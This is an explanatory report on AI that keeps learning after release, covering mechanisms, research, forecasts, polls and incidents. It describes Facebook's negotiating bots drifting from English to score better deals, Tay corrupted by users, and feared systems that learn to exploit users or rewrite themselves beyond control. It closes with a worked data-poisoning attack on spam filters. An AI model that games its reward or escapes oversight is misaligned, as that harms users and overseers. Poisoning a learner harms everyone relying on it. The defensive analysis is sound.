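# AI systems that learn on their own after deployment: the fears and the evidence

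## Fixed models and systems that change in use

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. A developer collects examples, trains a model on them, tests it and releases it. Some systems keep changing with use after release. The junk filter in an e-mail program, for example, adjusts when its user marks messages as junk or not. Most large models, including the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, stop learning before they are released, and their developers replace them with newer versions every few months.

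Many people and companies still worry that an AI system that teaches itself after release could drift into error or harm. That worry covers several mechanisms that have little in common technically. A chatbot that keeps notes about its user and a model that changes its own internal numbers have both learned after deployment, but they can go wrong in different ways, and the evidence on each differs. In the broad sense, learning after deployment means any lasting change in a system's behaviour that comes from what it encounters in use, whether the change is in the model itself, in stored notes or in the tools around it.

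### Weights, training and inference

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers in it. The numbers are its weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes them as the strengths of the connections between simple units: they begin as random values, and training adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its inputs. In symbols, the model is

y = f(x; w),

where x is the input (an e-mail, a question, an X-ray), w stands for all the weights and y is the output. Training is the search for values of w that give good outputs on the examples. Inference is the use of the formula afterwards: somebody supplies x, the computer works out y, and w stays as it was. In a fixed model w never changes after release. Medical regulators call such a model "locked".

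An online learner has a second formula, which runs after the first:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇loss.

The letter t counts the updates. The loss measures how wrong the last output was, and its gradient, ∇loss, gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase the loss fastest. The minus sign moves the weights in the opposite direction. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

A spam filter that looks for a single word, say "lottery", is small enough to work by hand. It has one weight. Its input x is 1 if a message contains the word and 0 if it does not, and its output is the estimated probability that the message is spam:

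y = 1 / (1 + e^(−wx)).

This is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose that w = 0 and a lottery message arrives. The output is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, no better than a coin toss. The user marks the message as spam, so the correct answer was 1. With the loss that engineers normally use for such a filter, the gradient is the output minus the correct answer, times x, or (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −0.5. With η = 0.2 the update is

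w = 0 − 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.1,

and the next lottery message gets 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1)), about 0.525.

So one click raises the output by two and a half percentage points. Reaching 0.9 takes about fifty clicks, because the steps shrink as the error does. If the user had clicked "not spam" by mistake, the weight would have moved just as far in the wrong direction, to −0.1, because the update rule treats correct and incorrect labels the same way. In a fixed version of the filter, the click has no effect, and lottery messages keep getting 0.5 until the developer trains a new version.

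A fixed model can give different answers to the same question, so a change in a chatbot's answers does not by itself show that the model has learned. Chatbots usually pick each next word partly by chance from a list of likely candidates. The company that runs the chatbot can also rewrite the hidden instructions at the top of every conversation, or route requests to another model, without changing any weights.

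### What can change after release

Several arrangements fall between a model that never changes and one that changes with every click. The table lists them from the shallowest change to the one that leaves the least time for checking.

| What changes after release | A real product | Who approves the change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A downloaded copy of Meta's Llama 3 answering single, unrelated requests | Nobody needs to; the file stays the same until its owner replaces it |
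| The current context | A temporary chat in ChatGPT | The user, by typing |
| Persistent memory | ChatGPT's memory feature | The software writes the notes; the user controls the setting |
| Weights, through periodic retraining | The successive models behind ChatGPT | The developer, before each release |
| Weights, through automated retraining in hours | The code editor Cursor, whose maker has shipped new weights as often as every five hours | Automatic tests that engineers set up beforehand |
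| Weights, through online learning | The junk filter in Mozilla's Thunderbird e-mail program, which keeps word statistics instead of a neural network's weights | The user, with each click; nobody at the developer looks at it |

The context is the text given to a language model: the conversation so far, any attached files and the hidden instructions. A model can learn a task from a few examples in that text, an ability called in-context learning, which OpenAI first demonstrated with GPT-3 in 2020. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could take a context of about two million tokens (word fragments), which Transformer puts at some 25 novels. The model loses whatever it learned from the context when the conversation ends.

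Persistent memory gets around this by adding saved text to the model's input. Transformer explains that Claude's memory is a separate database that the model can consult like a web link or an attachment. In symbols, y = f(x, m; w), where the notes m are part of the input and grow from session to session while the weights w stay fixed. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay from the second half of 2026, criticises Claude's memory for repeatedly bringing up irrelevant facts, such as how a question about fruit flies relates to the user's job search. This is a small, harmless example of a lasting change in behaviour without any change to the weights.

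Retraining changes the weights and produces a checkpoint, a saved version that somebody can test before release and roll back if it performs badly. Systems vary in how much of this testing people do. Noeri, a company that two Stanford professors founded to build self-improving AI for businesses, said at its launch in November 2026 that its system explains every change and sends it to a person for approval, much like a code review. The data company Snowflake publishes a guide to a more automated method, which compares the model in service, called the champion, with a possible replacement, called the challenger. Its worked example uses 8,000 synthetic loan applications spread over 20 weeks. The champion is trained on the first ten weeks and the challenger on a later ten-week period, and both are tested on applications from weeks 16 to 19, which neither has seen. If the challenger does significantly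 better, the software puts it into service without anyone approving that particular model. A person has approved only the test, so the safeguard depends on whether the test measures the right thing.

Online learning skips even that stage. The spam filter uses its new weight on the next message, and the developer can't restore an earlier version unless they saved one.

### Data drift and model change

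Engineers use "drift" for two different problems. In data drift, the model stays the same while its inputs, or the correct answers for them, change. For example, when spammers switch from writing "lottery" to writing "crypto", a spam filter's error rate changes even though its formula is the same as on release day. In model change, the system itself changes, so the same input gets a different output.

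Data drift calls for an update, whereas a model change that has gone wrong calls for halting updates and returning to an earlier checkpoint. A company that confuses the two may freeze a model when its market has changed, or retrain one whose problems began with the last retraining. In principle, engineers can tell them apart with a simple test. They keep a set of old inputs with the outputs the system gave at the time, then run the inputs again (for a chatbot, with randomness switched off or averaged out). If the outputs match, the model has not changed, and a rising error rate on new cases suggests that conditions outside it have.

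Factories offer a clear example of data drift. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. Each new configuration brought data unlike what the prediction model had learned from, while the older ones stayed in production. Keeping all the sensor data and retraining from scratch each time is often infeasible because the machines produce too much of it. Continual-learning methods, which train on new data while protecting what the model learned before, cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included plain fine-tuning, online learning and a separate model for each configuration. The study compared ways of updating, so it does not measure the cost of leaving the model unchanged. It does suggest that the method of updating matters a great deal, and that the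 most immediate form of learning is not necessarily the best. Suppliers have noticed the demand. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a continual-learning feature that MVTec, a maker of machine-vision software, has built for changing production lines.

More training data at the start would not solve the problem. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) point out that real-life data always contains cases missing from the training set and keeps changing, with unpredictable consequences for a system optimised on a fixed dataset. On this view, a fixed model carries its own risk, which grows as the model ages, and any assessment of the dangers of learning after deployment has to weigh them against that risk.

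### What happens to a chatbot conversation

When a user tells a chatbot that its answer was wrong and it gives a better one, the correction will usually hold for the rest of that chat, because it is part of the text the model processes for each further reply. The correction does not change the model's weights. Transformer notes that telling a model it did a good job does not change them either, and the next person to ask gets an answer from the same weights.

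The company may still store the conversation, the memory feature may extract a note from it, and the developer may use it to train a later model. The March 2026 version of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it" unless they opt out, which can sound like live learning. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes the sequence as data preparation, pre-training on a large body of material, post-training to shape behaviour, then evaluation and improvement after deployment. What a user types today can thus reach the weights only through a later training run, along with many other people's conversations.

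OpenAI makes conversations available for training by default on personal Free, Plus and Pro plans, but not on Business, Enterprise and Edu plans or through the API, which other companies' software uses to call its models, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Opting out applies only to new conversations. Memory has a separate switch, according to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, so a person who keeps their chats out of training can still have a chatbot that remembers them. Temporary chats create no memories, and OpenAI does not use them to improve its models while they remain temporary. The current policy also lists Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, alongside ChatGPT among the services for individuals.

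### Why most large models stay fixed

The long-standing technical obstacle is that a network trained on something new tends to lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Even if this problem were solved, companies would still have reasons not to let deployed systems keep learning.

A safety test or a customer's trial applies to a particular set of weights, so its result carries over to next week only if the weights stay the same. "If it worked yesterday, it should work today," Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said in an interview that IBM published in November 2025. He added that a continuously learning model could behave differently for different users, which would affect security and consistency. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that almost all current safety techniques aim to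 make a frozen set of weights behave well, and that he knows of little work on keeping a model sound through constant updates. He concludes, though one can accept the technical point without this political one, that governments should not yet lock in rules built around a single check before release, and should prefer monthly or quarterly inspections if they want checks at all.

Developers also cannot control what the public types. According to Transformer, if a model updated itself on every piece of user feedback, bad actors could easily make it racist, and enough updates from well-meaning users would erode its original training.

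Giving each user a private version of the weights would also be expensive, which public discussion mostly leaves out. A chip running a large model has to fetch the weights from memory, and one fetch can serve thousands of requests at once if they all use the same weights. Patel roughly calculates that hardware running DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, is efficient only when it processes more than 2,400 text sequences at once. Serving one person alone from a private version might be a hundredth as efficient, or less. A large company, unlike an individual, could generate enough traffic to run its own version efficiently.

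The calculation assumes that personal learning means changing all the weights. Low-rank adaptation needs less memory because it leaves the base model frozen and trains a small set of extra weights. Each set takes about as much memory as a short phone video, and Google already lets business customers adapt Gemini models this way. Transformer compares the method to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can amend a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle manual. Whether individuals ever get models that learn in their weights may depend on how much useful learning these small additions can hold.

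The gain may also be small while new models arrive so quickly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed in February 2026 that anyone who adds private learning to a model's weights has to start again every few months or stay one model behind.

### Nested Learning and the case for autonomous learning

Two widely discussed papers treat the fixed model as a defect to repair. The first, *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, 2025), compares current language models to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. It traces the problem to how often the parts of a model update. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the attention mechanism responds afresh to every word of the context (an update frequency of infinity), while the blocks that hold long-term knowledge never change after training (a frequency of zero).

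The researchers propose filling the gap between these extremes with a "continuum memory system", a chain of blocks that each have their own update frequency. Fast blocks adapt immediately but lose what they learned sooner than slow blocks, which rarely change. Because the blocks feed one another, the model can partly recover knowledge that a fast block has lost. The researchers combined this chain with a module that modifies itself as it processes input by generating its own training targets, and they called the result Hope.

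To test the idea on existing models, the researchers took two small versions of Llama 3, gave the knowledge blocks different update frequencies and trained the models further on 15 billion tokens. The models then had to sort text into categories that were introduced in stages: 150 kinds of request in one dataset, 77 kinds of banking query in another and 70 Wikipedia topics in a third. On all three, Hope was more accurate than in-context learning alone and elastic weight consolidation, an established method that slows changes to important weights, and had the best accuracy overall.

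Hope did less well on tests of retrieving facts hidden in a long text. The full design beat the other models that compress the text as they go, but an ordinary transformer did better on most of these tests. With several hidden keys in a text of 16,000 tokens, the transformer scored 61.4 and Hope 14.8; a variant of Hope that kept standard attention scored 60.8. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), Google's announcement of the work, claims better long-context memory management than "existing state-of-the-art models", but its chart for those tests leaves out the ordinary transformer. It also calls Hope a proof of concept, which seems right. All the results came from benchmark data, not from use by the public, and Goodhart judged at the time that they ease the problem of forgetting without solving it.

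The second paper proposes a research programme that has not yet produced a system. Emmanuel Dupoux and Jitendra Malik, who work at Meta's research laboratory and at universities, wrote it with Yann LeCun of New York University, a prominent critic of the idea that language models lead to human-level intelligence. They write that deployed models learn "essentially nothing". Engineers collect the data, design the training and rebuild the model when the world changes, so people do the work of learning for the system.

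The proposed design has three components. System A learns by observation, as infants pick up the sounds of their native language. It scales well, but it cannot decide what data to look for next, and it struggles to tell correlation from causation. System B learns by trial and error, as a child learns to walk. It can find new solutions, but it needs enormous numbers of attempts and a well-specified reward. System M is a controller that switches between the two and selects the data, which engineers do by hand today. The plan for building the design imitates evolution with two nested loops. The outer loop would search for good starting states and a good controller, and in the inner loop each candidate would learn over its lifetime.

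The claim that deployed models learn "essentially nothing" is true of their weights but overstated for the products, which have in-context learning and memory. The larger difficulty is System M, which would let the machine choose what it learns from. The people who run training now make that choice, and so also decide what a model should not learn. The paper argues that this change would make systems more reliable in a changing world. It would also remove the step at which a person now looks at the data.

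### The predictions for 2026

In the summer of 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". That December, his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. According to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that Google was exploring whether models can keep learning "out in the wild" after training.

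Others expected a longer wait. *Perspectives on continual learning*, a collection of forecasts with a small survey of AI safety researchers, quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who estimated in October 2025 that solving the remaining problems of AI agents, including continual learning, would take about a decade. Patel's median estimate for when an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person was 2032. In the survey, five of the seven who answered put the chance of widespread continual learners within three years below 50%. Seven people are too few to represent the field, and the answers to each forecasting question spanned 70 percentage points.

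By December 2026 the prediction had not literally come true. No leading developer appears to have released a general-purpose model whose weights keep learning from its users. In August Patel still wrote of continual learning as a future development. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes the current practice as storing text files in large databases and using software to place them in the agent's context at the right moment. In its November launch statement, Noeri called today's models "frozen once training is done", but it sells the alternative and so has an interest in saying this.

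Customers got faster retraining, with people in charge of it. According to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*, the start-up Trajectory collects feedback from its clients' applications and retrains open models on it, and its clients include the legal AI company Harvey and the finance company Rogo. Research went further than products. A November preprint described a model that edited its own weights, but The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication.

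Whether Douglas was wrong depends on what counts as learning. The survey's working definition required persistent updates during deployment, efficient gains in ability from those updates, and no catastrophic loss of old abilities. Two commenters objected that this seemed to require changes to the weights, which would exclude a model that writes down skills for itself. Mowshowitz had predicted in February that skills and context would work well enough. That month, the policy writer Dean Ball described Anthropic's Opus 4.6 returning to a two-month-old project, finding a data-preparation step that had caused trouble there, and planning for it in the new work. He struggled to see how this was not on-the-job learning.

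Patel answers with a thought experiment. A student tries the saxophone for the first time and leaves written notes for the next beginner, who does the same for the one after. He argues that no set of notes, however many students add to it, will let the last one play well at the first attempt, because at some point the experience has to go into the brain. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* accepts that everything today's systems retain from use is stored outside the weights, but considers it plausible that large contexts and good retrieval will be enough for practical purposes, much as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Both sides may be right, but about different kinds of work. Ball's example was a fact that fits in a sentence, and a good deal of office work consists of using such facts. The saxophone represents skills that nobody can write down, and the systems on sale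 at the end of 2026 could still gain those only when their developers trained the next version.

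## What the public and industry fear

Many people fear that AI systems learn from their users or soon will, though most large models on sale in 2026 do not. It is hard to say how many people have this fear because, although pollsters have asked about AI for a decade, no good survey appears to isolate the worry that a released system will keep learning and go wrong. The closest questions measure dislike of machines that make decisions on their own, fear of superintelligence, or objections to how companies use personal data.

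Learning and autonomy are easy to confuse. A system learns if its behaviour changes with experience, and it is autonomous if it acts without a person's approval. A lift runs without an operator but never learns, while a phone keyboard learns its owner's favourite words but only suggests them. Someone who says they fear "AI that thinks for itself" could mean either, and most polls don't record which.

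### The Royal Society survey

The oldest of the surveys, *Public Views of Machine Learning* (2017), comes closest to the question. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, commissioned it from Ipsos MORI. Interviewers spoke to 978 people aged 15 and over in homes across Great Britain in January and February 2016, long before ChatGPT. Only 9% had heard the term "machine learning", so the interviewers read out a definition. It combined learning and autonomy in one sentence, describing machines that can adapt, learn and decide things "on their own", with no person instructing them at each step.

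The interviewers then gave an argument for each side. They said machine learning might help to diagnose diseases or make public transport more efficient, but it had risks because "the learning process of a computer is not always perfect", which could be dangerous if a computer made a decision instead of a human. The public was evenly split, with 29% saying the benefits were bigger, 29% saying the risks were bigger and 36% saying they were equal. Because the question mentioned both imperfect learning and computers replacing human decision-makers, we can't tell from the answers which of the two worried people.

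The ratings of particular uses suggest that the word "learn" did not frighten people much by itself. People rated facial recognition computers that "learn identities" from CCTV to catch criminals most favorably of the eight uses, with 60% seeing bigger benefits than risks and 16% seeing bigger risks. Military robots that "make their own decisions" had the highest share seeing bigger risks, at 47%, while 22% saw bigger benefits. The comparison is rough because the two uses differ in more than wording.

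One experiment within the survey provides a cleaner comparison. Ipsos MORI divided the sample into two halves of 489 people and asked everyone to imagine handing their retirement savings to an investment company that used a computer that "can adapt to the financial market". For one half, the computer invested the money without anyone's authorisation; for the other, a human adviser decided whether to go ahead. The table shows the share of people who felt very or fairly comfortable with each version, and includes the two versions that the survey didn't test.

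| | A person approves each investment | The computer invests alone |
|---|---|---|
| The computer keeps adapting | 34% | 24% |
| The computer never changes | Not asked | Not asked |

The gap of ten points is the effect of autonomy. If we treat the halves as simple random samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.34 × 0.66 / 489 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 489) ≈ 0.029,

or about three points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The share who were "not at all comfortable" moved even more, from 25% with the adviser to 44% without. To find the effect of learning, a pollster would need the bottom row. Even with an adviser in charge, 62% were uncomfortable, and they may have disliked adaptive computers, computers in general or any gamble with a pension.

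Ipsos MORI also held two weekend workshops and two evening discussion groups, with 73 people in all, where the fear of machines that learn did come up. Some of the more cautious participants reasoned that a self-improving technology must make mistakes while it learns, and one Londoner had lost faith because of her phone's autocorrect. A participant in Birmingham clearly expressed the fear of drift, years before anyone could test it on a chatbot. The participant wondered about teaching ethics to a machine that also teaches itself: "might it not transform the ethics into something you didn't expect?"

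It was a minority theme. The researchers grouped the participants' concerns under four headings: that machine learning could harm people, replace them, depersonalise their lives or restrict their choices. Most participants had little interest in how the algorithms worked and assumed that nobody would use one that didn't work. The examples they were given may also have influenced their views. *Self-driving cars or predictive policing*, Rodriguez's press account of the survey, reports a criticism from the Cornell researcher Julia Powles, who thought that a striking case of breast cancer diagnosis had made participants too confident about medical uses in general.

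### Polls from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent British study covers particular uses of AI much better, but it leaves out learning after release. *How do people feel about AI?*, which the Ada Lovelace Institute carried out with the Alan Turing Institute and published in 2025, surveyed 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024. Respondents came from a randomly recruited panel, and 62% of those invited took part. They ticked their concerns on a list for each of eight uses of AI, and none of the lists included the concern that a system might change after release.

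Several survey items come near the fear of AI that learns after deployment. For driverless cars, 69% worried that they would not always work. For large language models, 50% worried about bias from the training data, which a fixed model has from its first day. The most common concern about cancer prediction was that doctors would rely too heavily on it (64%). People did want supervision to continue after release, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators, not only companies, could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm, a power regulators would need over both fixed and learning systems.

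American polls mostly measure views on AI autonomy, and the results heavily favor human involvement. eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good* describes a Quinnipiac University question about an AI tool that had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. That premise removes the most obvious practical reason for wanting a human involved, yet 81% still wanted a combination of AI and a human, and 3% would have relied on AI alone. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 34% would let AI assist with hiring decisions without making the final call, and 26% would let it assist with parole decisions. In an AP-NORC poll of October 2026, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), eight in ten wanted AI to stay under human control.

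Fear of AI acting on its own is also widespread, but fear of people using it to do harm is greater. In a YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults on 16–18 September 2026, covered in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use it to harm others. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released at the end of that month, 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, but the university's Brian O'Neill said that Americans were "much more worried" about harm by people using AI.

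Survey questions about superintelligence come closer to the fear of a system that improves itself. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters in September 2026 about a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a regulator existed and ban superintelligent programs. Of those polled, 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, support was 63%. The bill defines the banned programs by their ability to surpass human cognition and resist shutdown, so a model could meet the definition without having learned anything since its release. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a separate study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems.

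Some people may also be unsure what existing systems can do. The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2025) tested American adults and found that just under half could accurately judge AI's ability to deceive humans, and fewer could accurately judge its ability to avoid being shut down.

*What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports a smaller study in which 403 Americans, recruited online in October 2025, rated 16 concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation came first, followed by scams and authoritarian control. Handing increasing control to AI came seventh and superintelligence thirteenth, though the margins of error in the middle of the list overlap. Learning after release was not on the list, but the explanation of the fifteenth concern, relationships with AI, describes a real change after release. When one companion site updated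 its software, many users felt that their partners had suddenly developed something like Alzheimer's disease, and one wrote, "My wife is dead." The company had changed the system, which had not taught itself anything, but the users who depended on it would have felt the same loss either way.

None of these polls asked people whether they think a chatbot learns from them as they type. The closest questions were about data. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 83% were concerned about public bodies sharing people's data with private companies to train AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* reports that 56% of business owners and senior executives were concerned that competitors would benefit from models trained on their organisation's data, workflows or insights. Those executives assume that models learn from customers and worry about who profits,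 so they would object even if a model learned well from their data and didn't drift.

### Facebook's negotiating bots

Two news stories did a lot to spread the idea of machines that teach themselves. In July 2017, newspapers around the world reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots after they invented their own language. The exchange they printed looked strange because one bot kept repeating "to me", apparently while bargaining over some balls.

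The bots came from *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper that Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory and Georgia Tech had published the month before. The researchers wanted to build software that could negotiate with people. In the paper's game, two players had to divide a few books, hats and balls, and each had a private list of what every item was worth.

In training, a neural network first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. Two copies of it then bargained with each other thousands of times, and the training program adjusted their weights to increase the value of the items they won. The score depended only on the deal, so neither copy lost points for bad English. When the researchers updated both copies, the messages drifted away from human language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told the magazine *Fast Company* that saying "the" five times might come to mean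 wanting five of an item.

The researchers dealt with this by freezing one of the two copies. The frozen copy still negotiated like the people it had imitated, so the other copy had to keep using language it could respond to. Batra later objected to the headlines and said that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI.

The bots' weights changed during training in a laboratory, not after deployment, and the bots had no customers. Their language did drift, because the researchers wanted readable English but had not made it part of the score. The researchers could see and correct the problem because they were reading the output. A system that learned in use, with nobody reading its output, might drift for longer.

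### The model that "taught itself" Bengali

The second story aired in April 2023, when the CBS programme *60 Minutes* told viewers that a Google AI program had adapted on its own to Bengali, a language "it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior Google executive, said on the programme that the model could translate all of Bengali after very little prompting in the language.

Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who had worked at Google, checked the claim against Google's documentation for PaLM, the model in question, and found that the training data included Bengali. Bengali made up only about 0.026% of the data, but PaLM had trained on some 780 billion tokens, so it saw roughly 200 million tokens of Bengali. A person reading eight hours a day would need many years to read that much.

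Google's defence was that PaLM had been trained only to complete sentences, in Bengali among other languages, and not specifically to translate. This is a fair point about how general a language model's training can be, but it does not support the story as it was broadcast. The model had learned Bengali before release, while its weights were still changing, and the prompts drew on that earlier training. At most, some in-context learning took place.

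Google's staff had been late to discover an ability the model already had, so this was not learning after deployment either. The two look much the same from outside, but the difference matters for safety testing. A test before release can miss abilities that a fixed model has but its developers don't know about, and freezing the weights does not help.

### What companies and insurers worry about

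Businesses have more specific worries than the public. IBM's Gabe Goodhart feared that a model could come to behave differently for each user. Two customers could then report different faults in the same product, and the seller's engineers might be unable to reproduce either.

Another concern is who should pay when a system that has changed since its sale causes harm. The public was divided when Ipsos MORI asked who should bear the most responsibility if machine learning went wrong. 32% chose the organisation that used it, 20% the manufacturer, 10% the individual operator and 3% the machine. European law now gives a clearer answer. Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court deciding whether a product was defective must consider "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. According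 to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so it can't escape liability by arguing that the product learned the behaviour later.

Companies normally pass such risks to insurers, but some insurers do not want to take them. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies. One underwriter told the paper that the models were "too much of a black box". Berkley's proposed exclusion extended to "any actual or alleged use" of the technology. AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusions at that point.

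These exclusions do not distinguish between fixed and learning systems, and the insurers' biggest concern may apply more strongly to fixed ones, because copies with identical weights make identical mistakes. Suppose that 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of a costly chatbot error. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost always get between 70 and 130. Now suppose that all the companies use the same model, which has one hidden fault with a 1% chance per year of coming to light. The average is still 100 claims a year, but there are no claims in most years and 10,000 in a bad one.

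Systems that each learned separately from their own customers would spread this risk, but the insurer would then be covering a different version of the system from the one it examined. Some firms already sell cover for part of this problem. Since 2025 the start-up Armilla has offered policies through Lloyd's of London that pay out when an AI system performs worse than it did at the initial assessment. The *Financial Times* gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Data drift could cause such a fall as easily as a change in the model, so the policy is evidence that insurers expect performance to decline, but not that they expect learning after deployment to cause the decline.

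### Weapons that adapt in the field

Governments have been more explicit than anyone else about the fear of systems that learn, in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. In a 2018 working paper, China listed five characteristics of the weapons it thought the talks should address: lethality, full autonomy, the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it had started, indiscriminate effects and "evolution". By "evolution" it meant that a device could learn from its environment and "expand its functions and capabilities in a way exceeding human expectations".

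If a ban applies only to weapons that show all five characteristics, it will not cover autonomous weapons that do not learn. A drone that selects and kills people on its own with a fixed model, for example, would fall outside the ban because it does not evolve.

The International Committee of the Red Cross stated in May 2021, "Unpredictable autonomous weapon systems should be expressly ruled out." Its test is whether people can sufficiently understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects. A weapon that retrained itself during a battle would probably fail, since its users could not know what it would do next. A fixed model that nobody understands might fail too. The committee also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, whether or not they learn. This seems the better rule because it addresses the danger to the people attacked, regardless of how the software became dangerous.

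A 2023 US Defense Department directive requires an autonomous weapon to go through testing and evaluation again if its operating state changes, for example because of machine learning.

Known military practice so far looks more like periodic retraining. Reuters reported in December 2024 that the Ukrainian system OCHI had collected two million hours of battlefield drone video that could be used to train AI. In this approach, people gather the data and train the next model away from the front. Based on public evidence, a weapon that rewrites its own targeting during a mission is still conjecture.

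### Six fears in plain words

The polls suggest that people would feel safer if a human made the final decision. Human approval addresses the fear of autonomy, but it does less to address the fear of learning. An adviser who approves investments one at a time can stop a bad one but still fail to notice that the computer's suggestions have been getting slightly riskier every week. If the system learns from approvals, the adviser is also training it. Apart from autonomy, the fear of learning after deployment covers six different things that might go wrong.

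1. Users corrupt it. People feed the system bad examples, on purpose or by accident, and it adopts them. The usual example is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016.

2. It reinforces its own mistakes. A junk filter wrongly hides a friend's messages, the user never sees them and so never corrects the filter, and the filter takes the silence as a sign that it was right.

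3. It learns to please or exploit. The system finds out what earns approval, clicks or money and does more of that, even where it is bad for the user. Facebook's bots showed a harmless laboratory version when they gave up English for better deals.

4. It forgets what made it safe. New lessons overwrite old ones, including the refusals and cautions that its developers trained into it. The participant in Birmingham who worried about a machine transforming its ethics was close to this.

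5. It rewrites itself beyond control. The system changes its own code, goals or training, each version builds the next, and people can no longer understand or stop it. Of the six, this one depends most on autonomy as well as learning, and it comes nearest to what the polls on superintelligence measure.

6. It changes so that earlier tests no longer apply. Nothing need have gone wrong at all. A hospital, an insurer or an army approved one system and is now using another, and nobody has checked whether the approval still holds.

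## Corruption by users and attackers

A system that learns from its users gives each of them some influence over everyone else's results. Most people use that influence to correct real mistakes, some use it carelessly, and a few deliberately teach the system something false, which engineers call data poisoning. But people also blame learning for bad behaviour that had another cause, so it is useful to ask in each case whether fixed weights would have prevented the behaviour.

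### How many false labels flip a spam filter

Suppose a company runs one spam filter for all its staff and retrains it every week on everybody's mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), describe how SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time, scores each word by counting:

score = (H × s) / (H × s + S × h).

S and H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and s and h are how many of each contain the word. A score of 0 means the word has appeared only in legitimate mail, and a score of 1 means only in spam.

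Say the company has 1,000 messages of each kind, and the word "invoice" appears in 10 spam messages and 40 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.2. An employee with a grudge now marks k new messages about invoices as spam, which raises both s and S by k. The score passes 0.5 when

1,000 × (10 + k) > 40 × (1,000 + k),

or when k is greater than 31.25. So 32 false labels are enough. If the filter judged messages by this word alone, with a cut-off of 0.5, everyone's invoices would now go to the junk folder. (SpamBayes combines the scores of up to 150 words, so one word rarely decides the matter.)

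More mail on other subjects gives little protection. If the company had ten times as many messages but still only 50 about invoices, 31 false labels would be enough. Honestly labeled messages protect a word mainly when they contain it. A new supplier's name that has appeared in one spam message and four legitimate ones also scores 0.2, but four false labels are enough to flip it.

A fixed filter would ignore all of these labels, but it would also miss new kinds of spam. A company that wants its filter to keep learning can instead limit each person's influence. If the filter counted at most five labels from each employee, the saboteur would need six accomplices to flip "invoice". The limit would not protect the supplier's name, which takes only four labels to flip.

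### Poisoned spam filters in 2008

Nelson and his colleagues at Berkeley imagined a weaker attacker than this employee, an outsider who could only send mail. The company correctly labelled all of his messages as spam, but they contained so much ordinary vocabulary that the filter came to associate normal language with spam. Checking the labels would not have helped, because they were correct.

The researchers tested this on 10,000 messages from a public archive, half of them spam. When poisoned messages made up 1% of the training data, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests because the poisoned messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained over six times as many words as all the other messages combined.

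In a narrower attack, the attacker tried to hide one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who could guess 30% of the words in that message changed how the filter classified it 60% of the time.

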